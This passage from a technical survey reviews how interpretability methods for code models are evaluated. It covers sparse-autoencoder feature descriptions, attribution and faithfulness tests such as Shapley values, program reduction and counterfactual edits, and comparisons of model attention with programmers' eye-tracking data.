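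Some clusters mixed control flow, error handling and the use of identifiers, and fitted no single label. These might be what the method is meant to find, since nobody would have listed such concepts in advance, but they count as failures in any score based on labelled units. A high share of labelled clusters is therefore evidence that a model's units match familiar concepts, but it gives little evidence of whether the method can find unfamiliar ones.

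### Splitting a hidden state into sparse features

K-means puts each hidden state into exactly one cluster, whereas the state for `limit` in `item > limit` might reflect that it is a parameter, that it is a number and that it is half of a comparison. A sparse autoencoder can represent all of these at once. It is a second network, trained on the hidden states of the first, and it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

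where $h$ is the hidden state, $\hat{h}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with values 2.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + 2.0\,d_{12} + 0.5\,d_{907}$. Training minimises

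$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

where $\Omega(z)$ is either the number of active features or the sum of their activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts against accuracy. There are usually many more features than numbers in the hidden state, often tens of thousands, but nearly all are at zero for any one token. *Position* (2025), which makes the case for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, gives the intuition behind this: a whole dataset covers a great many concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few.

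Nothing in the training objective mentions concepts or people. Whether the features mean anything has to be established afterwards.

### Testing a description

The standard procedure starts by collecting passages on which a feature fires (has an activation above zero). A language model reads them and writes a short description of the feature, which a second model, the judge, uses to try to predict where the feature will fire in new text. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) lists three versions of the test. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, it predicts only whether the feature fires on a highlighted token.

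Suppose a feature fires on `while i < n:` and similar lines, and a language model describes it as "loop conditions." A detection test on eight new lines might look like this:

| Line | Fires? | Prediction from "loop conditions" | Prediction from "comparisons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while j < size:` | yes | yes | yes |
| `while left != right:` | yes | yes | yes |
| `while x >= 0:` | yes | yes | yes |
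| `while queue:` | no | yes | no |
| `if item > limit:` | yes | no | yes |
| `total += 1` | no | no | no |
| `return total` | no | no | no |
| `limit = 4` | no | no | no |

"Loop conditions" gives six correct predictions out of eight, or 75%, while "comparisons" gives eight. Without the fourth and fifth lines, both descriptions would score 100%, and nobody would have noticed that "loop conditions" was the wrong name. Most loop conditions in ordinary code contain a comparison, so a random sample of lines could easily lack cases that distinguish the two descriptions.

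*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the evidence for descriptions of features. It rates the evidence as weak if it consists only of passages on which the feature fires, and moderate if the description predicts which unseen passages the feature fires on and which it doesn't. Strong evidence needs difficult negative cases and counterexamples, and the description must distinguish the feature from similar ones.

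Paulo and Belrose object to using descriptions at all, because a low score may mean either that the feature is incoherent or that the language model described it badly. Some features may also have a meaning that people can grasp but can't put briefly into words. They propose intruder detection instead, in which a judge sees five passages, four on which the feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With the lines above, the judge might see the three comparisons in `while` loops, `if item > limit:` and `return total`. The last is clearly the intruder, even if the judge can't say what the others have in common.

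They tried this on 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2, and served as the human judges themselves. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% on passages where the feature was most active. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as the humans, with a correlation of 0.85, close to the 0.87 between the two human judges on a smaller set. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.64.

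These results are for general text, and nobody has shown that language models agree with programmers to the same degree about code. Intruder detection can also show that a feature is coherent without showing which concept it matches, which is the weakness that the sample of eight lines was meant to expose. The intruder is a passage that activates some other feature, so it will usually be about something unrelated. A feature for all comparisons and a feature for comparisons in loops would therefore probably get similar scores.

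### Sparse features in code models

Vasson and colleagues compared sparse features with a set of human concepts, their eleven variable roles. In each of five models, they picked the feature for each role that best distinguished variables with the role from similar variables without it. The AUC of these single features averaged between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the model, compared with about 0.91 for a probe on the whole hidden state. Combining 64 features raised the AUC to between 0.85 and 0.88. So the features contain most of the information about roles, but it is spread over many of them.

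The single features that best match a variable's role tend to be broader than the role. One that tracks "steppers", variables that move through a predictable sequence, is described as "loop variables and iterators". It fires on `i = i + 3` inside a loop, and also on English prose about "the i'th color". The feature for variables that hold the best value found so far is described as "highest or lowest extremes" and fires on a sentence about the lowest fares. A programmer would understand both descriptions. But for the best-value role, a simple classifier that used only short character sequences from the code did better than the feature. Its average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the feature and 0.50 for a random ranking.

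The autoencoder also loses information. When Vasson and colleagues trained probes on the reconstructed hidden states, the probes were 4 to 12 percentage points worse than probes trained on the original states at ranking a variable above an edited version that no longer had the role. The model may therefore represent a concept that is missing from the autoencoder's features.

Two studies of whether code is correct report much higher numbers, but these need careful interpretation. Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems and looked for features that, just before the model began its answer, predicted whether the answer would pass its tests. The best feature for predicting incorrect answers had an F1 of 0.821, and the best for correct answers had an F1 of 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness,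 and that the feature for incorrect answers could serve as an error alarm.

But F1 depends on how common the target is. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 116 correct and 272 incorrect answers. Calling every answer in that set incorrect would give an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the feature for incorrect answers. That feature's precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 imply that it flagged about 381 of the 388 answers, including 113 of the 116 correct ones. Calling every answer correct would give an F1 of 0.460. The feature for correct answers beats that baseline, although its F1 is lower than the other feature's. Both features had an AUC of only about 0.6.

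Their tests of another feature, which is active more often before correct answers, also cast doubt on the label "correctness". When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write this feature's direction into its hidden states, 83.6% of the correct answers became incorrect, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. But these answers became comments or empty strings, which suggests that the direction has more to do with producing code at all than with getting it right.

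In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) took pairs of buggy and repaired functions, selected the features whose activations differed most between the two, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on those features. With features from Gemma 2B, the F1 was 0.89 on one dataset, well above fine-tuned models such as GraphCodeBERT. That dataset has 90 bugs, so a test set of 20% contains about 36 functions. On a larger dataset of 162 artificial bugs, the best F1 was 0.67, the same score that labelling every function buggy would give if half of them were. To show what the features mean, Melo and colleagues give individual examples, such as a feature that is more active where a buggy function assembles a web address, which is weak evidence by the standard of Lamsiyah and colleagues.

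### Missed cases and unreliable benchmarks

A feature may fire on only some of the cases its description covers. The usual tests tend to miss this because they take their positive examples from passages on which the feature fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then measured the feature's sensitivity, meaning the share of the ten that activated it. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

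The new passages that failed to activate a feature seem to have been good imitations of its other examples. To check whether poor imitation explained the failures, people compared them with passages that did activate the feature, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

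On these figures, only 6% of well-described features have the problem, so it is a weak reason to dismiss sparse features. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, which either fired too rarely or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in autoencoders with more features. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. In code, a feature for comparisons might not fire on `x != null` because a feature for null checks fires instead. The information is still there, but someone who used the comparison feature to find every comparison would miss those lines.

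A more serious criticism is that high description scores may not depend on anything the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, autoencoders trained on models with random weights received average scores similar to those for trained models. Even an untrained network gives different hidden states to different words, so a feature that fires on the word `while` would be easy to describe whether or not the network was trained. Average scores can therefore fail the standard check of randomising the model's weights, even when the descriptions are accurate.

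In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing autoencoders, and recommended dropping two metrics that performed badly. Both switch off the features tied to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers, and at some settings both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained. Description scoring was much more consistent. Its scores averaged 0.839 over five runs on the same autoencoder, and a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be chance.

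A steady metric could still fail to tell similar autoencoders apart. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that stood out from the noise. Description scoring was not among the seven, and four of them measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states. The metrics' rankings of the variants also barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.08, though this rose to 0.44 for autoencoders of very different designs. These findings mostly affect claims that one autoencoder is slightly better than another, and a particular feature's description can still be accurate. Chanin also couldn't check description scores against a known right answer, because his artificial data, where the true features are known, contain no language to describe.

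The most reliable metric in the audit is based on training small probes on a few features at a time, using 113 labelled datasets. The best available way of comparing sparse autoencoders therefore depends on a list of properties chosen in advance, which sparse autoencoders were meant to make unnecessary.

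## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour

Unlike the scores for probes and features, a faithfulness score depends on how the model's output responds when its input changes. Researchers treat the explanation as a prediction of that response, then test it by changing the input and running the model again.

An explanation that can't predict what happens when the input changes doesn't explain the model's behaviour, even if it looks sensible. In the `average_price` example, only renaming revealed that a sensible explanation was wrong about the model. A developer who believed such an explanation of a vulnerability detector might rewrite the code it pointed to and find that the detector still flags it.

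These tests don't need a list of concepts chosen in advance or people to judge the explanations. Many only require running the model, so they also work on systems whose weights are secret. The hard part is deciding which changes to the input make a fair test.

### Gradients and Shapley values

The cheapest attribution methods use gradients. If $f$ is the model's score for its output and $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ at the model's input, then

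$$\text{saliency}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert, \qquad \text{input} \times \text{gradient}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

Gradient saliency measures how quickly the score changes when the token's vector moves slightly in the most sensitive direction. It is never negative, so unlike input times gradient, it can't separate evidence for the output from evidence against it. If the model only added up weighted inputs, input times gradient would equal the drop in the score from replacing the token's vector with zeros.

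Real models are not that simple. Suppose a vulnerability detector adds up evidence into a total $z$ and converts it to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In one program, the total is 6, all of it from a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. The confidence is 0.998, so close to the maximum of 1 that a slight change in the evidence hardly changes it. Input times gradient therefore gives the call a score of only 0.015, although removing the call would lower the confidence to 0.5. Taking the gradient of the total instead of the confidence would fix this example, but values anywhere inside a network can level off in the same way.

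Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that gradients measure the effect of infinitesimal changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing something. The two effects match only if the model is close to linear over the whole change, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that. For code, an infinitesimal change also doesn't correspond to any real edit, because there is no token halfway between `<` and `<=`.

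Shapley values use whole changes. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For part $i$ of an input with $n$ parts,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts and $v(S)$ is the model's confidence when it receives only the parts in $S$. The formula averages what part $i$ adds over every order in which the parts could arrive.

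Take two code fragments, A and B. The model's confidence is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.8, exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The values always add up to the total change in this way, which is the method's main attraction. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. A function of 40 tokens has about 1.1 trillion subsets, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. FeatureSHAP's larger units also reduce the number of subsets.

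### Removing the important parts, or keeping only those

Given an explanation that selects some parts $r$ of an input $x$ as the most important, two simple scores test the selection:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Here $p$ is the model's confidence in its original output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in $p$ when the selected parts are removed, and larger is better. Sufficiency is the drop in $p$ when only the selected parts are kept, and smaller is better. With the fragments above, an explanation that selects A has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Selecting B gives 0.4 and 0.6, which is worse on both. An explanation that selected everything would do very well on both, so comparisons are fair only between selections of the same size.

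The two scores measure different things. Suppose a function has two unchecked copies, and the detector's confidence is 0.9 when at least one is present and 0.1 when neither is. Selecting one copy gives perfect sufficiency, because the confidence stays at 0.9 when only that copy remains. It also gives a comprehensiveness of zero, the worst possible, because the other copy keeps the confidence at 0.9 when the selected one is removed. The Shapley value of each copy is 0.4.

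All these calculations assume that running the model on part of a program is meaningful. Removing `items` from `for item in items:` leaves a line that no longer parses, and filling the gap with a blank or a random token is little better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robin* that when a model's accuracy falls after such a change, nobody can tell whether the model has lost evidence it was using or just performs badly on input unlike anything in its training. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to SHAP.

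The objection is somewhat weaker for code completion models, because invalid code isn't always unfamiliar to them. They constantly receive programs that don't parse, since people ask for completions in the middle of a line. But that code usually breaks off at the cursor, whereas these tests leave gaps throughout the program.

### Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

Program reduction deletes as much of a program as possible without changing the model's prediction, leaving little more than what is sufficient for that prediction. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) does this with delta debugging, an algorithm from software testing that programmers use to shrink an input that makes a program fail.

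Suppose a program has eight tokens and the model needs only the third and sixth to make its prediction. The algorithm first tries each half alone, and both fail. It then divides the program into four pairs. No pair is enough alone, so it tries leaving out one pair at a time. Leaving out tokens 1 and 2 works, so it continues with the remaining six, then discards 7 and 8, then 4, then 5. It stops when removing any single remaining token would change the prediction.

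Rabin and colleagues tested four models from before 2021. Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict the name of a Java method from its body. A recurrent network and a small transformer look for misused variables in Python by pointing to the wrong variable and its replacement. For correct predictions, reduction removed on average 62% and 61% of the tokens eligible for removal with the naming models, and 94% and 89% with the misuse models. Every variable had to stay in the misuse task because each is a possible answer, so the high removal rates mean that those models needed little besides the variables in order.

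One of the methods sets up a screen in an Android app, and Code2Vec correctly named it `onCreate`. A programmer could have guessed the name from several clues, including a call that sets the screen's content and a call to the parent class's own `onCreate`. Rabin and colleagues deleted characters from the method one at a time until its body contained only `s.onCreate();`, and Code2Vec still gave the name a probability of 0.79. The prediction therefore didn't depend on the Android clues or on the word `super`, which marks the call as one to the parent class. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts and make almost no use of the function as a whole. About as much code could be deleted without changing the prediction when it was wrong (65%) as when it was correct (63%), so a short reduced program does not indicate that the prediction is right.

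The `onCreate` result shows that one call was enough for the prediction, but not that the model ignored everything else when given the full method, because reduction discards any code the model doesn't need to make the same prediction. The result can also depend on the unit of deletion. For another method, which Code2Vec correctly named `main`, deleting whole nodes of the syntax tree left an empty method with the parameter `String args`, while deleting characters left a body that still contained a call to `Main`. Someone who saw only one of these results could reasonably take it as the explanation.

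The problem of unnatural inputs is also worst here. The misuse models accept any sequence of tokens, and their reduced programs were fragments such as `mtime = file` followed by unconnected names. Whether this matters depends on the kind of prediction. A naming model chooses from hundreds of thousands of names, so it is unlikely to keep predicting `onCreate` by accident. But half of the 2,000 Python functions had no bug, and the correct answer for those was the default, "no bug", which a model could keep giving after almost any deletion.

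One remedy is to delete only what the grammar allows. In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) removed whole branches of each program's parse tree, so every candidate was still valid Java. With the older approach, only about 10% of candidates were valid. On 350 Java methods, the new approach removed about 20% more tokens and took about 5 steps instead of 20 or more. For methods of around 100 lines, the reduction time fell from 17 minutes to 8.

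They also tested whether the surviving tokens predict the model's behaviour on full programs. For each of ten common method names, they called a token "key" if it appeared in at least half of the reduced programs. They then renamed one variable at a time to `var` and counted how often the predicted name changed.

| What they renamed | Code2Vec | Code2Seq |
|---|---|---|
| Any variable in the full program | 10.7% | 14.1% |
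| A key variable in the full program | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| Any variable in the reduced program | 46.6% | 65.0% |

The last row is weak evidence, because reduction stops just before the prediction changes. The middle row is better evidence, because renaming a variable leaves a normal program, and key variables still mattered more than others. But even with Code2Seq, renaming a key variable left the prediction unchanged 62% of the time. For methods named `get`, Code2Seq had no key tokens.

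Syntactically valid code can still be unusual. For example, an empty method that takes a `String args` parses, but few such methods would appear in a training set. Following the grammar therefore answers only part of the objection.

### Whether the shrunken program still has the bug

Reduction is more informative when researchers can check the remaining code for whatever determines the right answer. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja and colleagues (2021) applied it to vulnerability detectors. They shrank code that a detector had flagged as vulnerable for as long as the detector kept flagging it, then checked whether the vulnerability was still there. If it was gone, the detector must have been responding to something else. Rabin and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the detectors had picked up noise in the dataset instead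 of the real signals.

This property, signal awareness, gives a stricter way to score detectors. If a detector flags 90 of 100 vulnerable functions, but the vulnerability survives reduction in only 50 of those 90, the detector scores 50% instead of 90%. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show the difference, because a detector that relies on an accidental pattern will do well on any test set with the same pattern.

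The stricter score can also be too harsh. If a detector responds both to the unchecked copy and to some irrelevant pattern, and either is enough for a flag, reduction can delete either one and keep the other. Whether the detector passes could then depend on the order of deletion. Detectors also have only two possible answers, and one that tends to call unfamiliar input vulnerable would keep flagging meaningless fragments. It would seem to rely on noise even if it judged complete functions by their real flaws. Deleting only what the grammar allows would reduce the second problem but not the first.

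### Counterfactual edits

A researcher can also replace code with other code that a programmer might have written, instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual explanation as an edit that changes both the model's prediction and the correct answer, and leaves a program that still looks like the ones the model was trained on. An adversarial example, by contrast, changes the prediction but not the correct answer.

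They worked with three models at Facebook that review proposed code changes. One predicts whether a change will slow the system down, another whether its test plan needs a screenshot, and the third whether it might spread untrusted data. To find an edit, the method hides one or more tokens and uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden tokens, to generate likely replacements. It keeps any replacement that reverses the prediction. If none does, it hides more tokens. When it changes a name, it changes every occurrence.

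In the main illustration, a programmer has replaced a specialised call with a general one, `genHandle`, and the first model predicts a slowdown. Changing `genHandle` to `genSimple` removes the prediction, so the developer knows to look at that call and can ignore the rest. Changing the last line to return `await 5` might also have removed the prediction, but that code makes no sense, and the result would reflect the model's fragility more than the slowdown.

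A counterfactual is faithful in the narrow sense that the edit reverses the prediction, but it is less clear what it implies about other edits. `genSimple` differs from `genHandle` in both function and spelling, and a model that reacted only to the word "Simple" would produce the same explanation. There may also be many counterfactuals, and the search found 124 for one change of 301 tokens.

The method can't enforce the second condition either, because it has no access to the correct answers. Cito and colleagues assume that an accurate model's prediction will usually change when the correct answer does. They report that the exceptions, which are nonsensical counterfactuals, were often a sign that the original prediction was wrong. In a study, three engineers and researchers correctly judged whether a prediction was right in 26 of 30 cases and found the explanations useful in 25. Some of the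 other five explanations contained edits that were plausible word by word but impossible as code, such as a call to a method that the class doesn't have.

Cito and colleagues also compared counterfactuals with reasons that experts had written for the third model's task. They report a match in 10 of 11 cases, but this is easy to overrate. They began with 30 code changes and kept only the 11 for which their method found a counterfactual of five tokens or fewer. Two of the researchers judged the matches, and an overlap of half the tokens in any one of up to five explanations was enough to count. Agreement with experts also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They then compared their method with an older one that deletes tokens, which won or tied in only 2 of the 11 cases. This comparison also measures plausibility, because an explanation could win only if it matched the experts'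 reasons.

### Causal effects from code that people wrote

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to compare existing programs instead of editing them. Palacio and colleagues' do-code compares a model's performance on two collections of real code that differ in some property, such as methods before and after a bug fix. The collections may also differ in other ways, so do-code has to correct for those differences.

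It has four steps. The researcher draws a graph of what might affect what, works out from the graph which factors to control for, estimates the effect, and tries to refute the estimate. The second step rests on the difference between two formulas:

$$p(Y \mid t) = \sum_z p(Y \mid t, z)\,p(z \mid t), \qquad p(Y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z p(Y \mid t, z)\,p(z)$$

$Y$ is the model's performance, $t$ is the property and $z$ stands for the other factors, such as length. The first formula describes what a researcher would observe, and the second describes what would happen if someone could set the property without changing anything else.

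Suppose a model's average error is 2 on long methods and 1 on short ones, whether or not the method has a bug. If 80% of the buggy methods are long and only 20% of the fixed ones are, the observed errors are 1.8 and 1.2, and bugs appear to increase the error. The second formula weights both groups as half long and half short, so both errors become 1.5 and the apparent effect disappears.

The earlier result about buggy code comes from 64,722 Java methods and three of the ten models: two recurrent networks and a small GPT-2, all trained by Palacio and colleagues. Before they controlled for factors such as complexity and the number of lines, loops and variables, the distance between the distributions of error on buggy and fixed code was 0.73, 0.23 and 0.67 for the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1. After they controlled for these factors, the estimated effects of bugs on the error were all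 smaller than 0.001. The estimates hardly moved when the researchers added a random factor, simulated a hidden one or dropped part of the data, and they fell to about zero when a random label replaced the real property, as they should.

Their conclusion that the strong association came from confounding is less secure than it looks from these numbers. The distance compares whole distributions, while the effect is a difference between averages in the units of the error, so comparing a large distance with a tiny effect doesn't show how much the correction changed. It would be better to compare the difference in average error before and after the correction. A bug fix also tends to change only a few tokens, so a model could react strongly at the bug and still have almost the same average error over the whole method.

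The refutation tests showed that one result was unreliable. Removing comments appeared to have almost no effect on the models, but that estimate changed under the tests, and Palacio and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from it. Few other methods in this area include a test that can be used to reject their results. However, the tests can't show that the graph includes every factor that matters, so that remains an assumption.

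### Retraining a model on the selected parts

Robin addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training new models only on partial programs. For each program, a network called the interpreter selects the ten most important features. Two other networks, called approximators, have the same design as the classifier being explained. One learns to classify the program from the selected features, and the other learns to do so from the remaining features. The interpreter is trained to make the first approximator succeed and the second fail.

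Li and colleagues also wanted explanations that stay the same when a program is rewritten without changing what it does. Their opening example uses an earlier method, by Zou and colleagues, to explain the classification of a program that compares two strings. Renaming the program's variables left the classification unchanged but changed four of the five features the method ranked as most important. Li and colleagues therefore trained Robin to select similar features for equivalent versions of a program.

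They tested it on one classifier that identifies the author of a C++ program and another that identifies which of 104 problems a C program solves. The table gives the share of programs for which the classifier made its original prediction from the selected features alone.

| Method | Author: original classifier | Author: retrained network | Problem: original classifier | Problem: retrained network |
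|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 2.0% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| LIME (fits a simple model to small changes) | 0.5% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Zou and colleagues | 33.3% | 69.6% | 18.8% | 31.6% |
| Robin | 13.7% | 92.7% | 20.7% | 83.7% |

If Li and colleagues are right about unfamiliar inputs, the figures for the retrained network are the fair ones, and Robin's selections are excellent. But those figures measure what a new network can learn from the selected features, which may not be what the original classifier used. The interpreter is built from part of the classifier and trained to make the approximator succeed, so it might learn to encode the answer by selecting one set of features for one author and a different set for another, whether or not those features mattered to the classifier. This problem doesn't affect tests on the original classifier, which did better on the author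 task with the older method's features than with Robin's.

Robin's explanations were more stable. The overlap between the features selected before and after a rewrite was 0.93 for authors and 0.53 for problems, compared with 0.37 and 0.39 for the older method and less than 0.1 for LIME. More stable explanations aren't always more faithful, however. A classifier might recognise an author by variable names in one version of a program and by layout in another. A faithful explanation would then have to change, which Robin's training discourages. Li and colleagues did not test Robin on pretrained models such as CodeBERT, so it's unclear how far these results apply to language models.

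### Limiting the test to changes the model was trained for

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, propose changing the training of the model itself. They define an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that its scores predict the effects of changes to the model's input or internal states, within some tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi$$

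Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's score for output $y$, and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the change that the attribution predicts. The second condition, validity, is that a change to the input counts only if it resembles the training data or the model was explicitly trained to handle it.

The tolerance is necessary because parts of an input interact. If we use confidence as the score in the earlier example, removing A lowers it by 0.6, removing B lowers it by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. If each drop is predicted by adding the scores of the removed parts, no pair of scores can match all three drops, because 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, not 0.8. The best pair is off by about 0.07. The Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.3, give the exact drop for removing both, but are off by 0.1 for removing either one alone. They would therefore count as faithful with a tolerance of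 0.1 but not with one of 0.05.

The definition of validity takes account of the objection about unnatural inputs, so whether a blank is a fair way to remove a token depends on the model. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which anything from none to all of the tokens had been hidden, so it can handle hidden tokens. The company reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and competitive performance is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

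Most of the code experiments described here would need to be rechecked under this rule. Reducing code to loose tokens clearly fails it for models trained on whole functions. Ordinary renaming and comparisons of real code probably pass. So does another experiment by Palacio and colleagues, who hid tokens from CodeBERT, a model trained to fill in hidden tokens. CodeBERT reconstructed 8,299 Python functions less well when random tokens were hidden than when the same number were hidden from a particular kind of syntax-tree node. They took this as a sign that the model doesn't fully capture the structure of code. Even this experiment may only partly satisfy the rule, because training on a few hidden tokens may not prepare a model for many.

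Researchers can further train an existing model on inputs with missing words if its original training lacked them, as Khati and colleagues did. Madsen and colleagues accept this approach but expect it to give weaker guarantees than requiring the model to handle such inputs from the start of training. The explanations and their scores also then describe the retrained model, and may not hold for the one developers are using.

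The rule is a problem for anyone concerned with unusual input. An attacker who wants to slip a vulnerability past a detector will look for code unlike anything in its training data. An explanation tested only on familiar changes could be faithful by this definition and still fail to predict how the detector would respond to such code.

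## Scoring a model by whether it attends where programmers attend

A faithful explanation can reveal that a model relied on the wrong thing. If a model summarized `count_above` using only the function's name, an explanation that credited the name would pass the tests of faithfulness, but someone would still have to decide whether the name was a good enough basis for the summary. Comparing the model with programmers offers a standard for that decision.

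Programmers given the same code and the same task tend to concentrate on similar parts of it, which suggests that some parts matter more for the task and that skilled readers know how to find them. A model that weighs the same tokens is less likely to be "right for the wrong reason", as *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021) puts it, through some accident of its training data. Its behaviour is also easier to describe, because "it concentrated on the loop condition" means something to a developer and a direction in a 768-dimensional space does not. This standard also comes from watching programmers work, whereas most probes test for concepts from compilers.

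On the model's side, most of these comparisons use attention weights, and researchers disagree about whether those weights explain anything.

### Recording where programmers look

An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) recorded about 600 fixations per session while developers answered questions about programs in an ordinary code editor. To match each fixation to a character, they used a fixed-width font and logged which lines were visible. Because people take in more than one character at a time, the researchers also credited characters up to four places to either side and one line above or below. A fixation on the middle of `limit` on line 4 of the counting function would therefore also count towards `>`, `items` on the line above and `+= 1` on the line below. This method is better at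 identifying which region of code a developer is looking at than which operator.

A cheaper method is to blur the code and reveal only what is near the cursor. Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023), in *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, built an editor that does this while people fix bugs. Moving the mouse or keyboard cursor to a token reveals it and up to three tokens on either side on the same line. The code blurs again after three seconds without activity. This needs no special equipment, so people can take part remotely. To check the method, the researchers gave ten people ten questions each, where the answer lay in a known part of the code, typically two lines out of about 47. On average, 69.3% of the recorded attention fell on that part.

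But blurring prevents people from skimming, and Paltenghi and colleagues argue that having to uncover code may change how people explore it. Blurring also can't show which of several neighbouring tokens someone is reading. Line 4 of the counting function has only five tokens, so placing the cursor on `>` reveals them all, and they all get equal credit. Huber and colleagues found that a narrower window hardly changed their results unless it contained a single token. However, they simulated the narrower windows by crediting random tokens within each original window, so this doesn't show which token people were reading.

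Researchers can also ask people to mark the tokens they consider important. The marks identify exact tokens, but they record what people believe about their own reasoning. People may leave out code that they read only to rule something out, or mark whatever they think an expert would mark. Eye tracking and blurring avoid this problem but can't distinguish importance from difficulty. A programmer might spend ten seconds on an expression because it determines the answer or because it is badly written.

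Huber and colleagues then turn the session into a human attention map, which scores each token by the time it was visible divided by the length of the session. If someone reveals all of line 4 for six seconds, line 5 for three and line 6 for one, the tokens on those lines score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and all the others score 0. The map leaves out the order of events, so it doesn't show that people in the repair sessions mostly read for the first three-quarters of the time and edited in the last quarter, or that they kept switching between the faulty line and the rest of the code.

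### Comparing two rankings of the same tokens

A model also needs a single score per token. It has a separate set of attention weights for each layer and head, and often for each token it writes, so researchers have to combine them, usually by averaging. The resulting scores are in different units from the time people spend looking, so most studies compare only the order in which people and the model rank the tokens. Spearman's rank correlation is

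$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(R_h, R_m)}{\sigma_{R_h}\,\sigma_{R_m}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $R_h$ and $R_m$ are the human and model ranks, $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The second form applies when no tokens are tied. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. For the five tokens on line 4, the ranks might be:

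| Token | Rank for people | Rank for the model | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| `limit` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `item` | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| `if` | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| `:` | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

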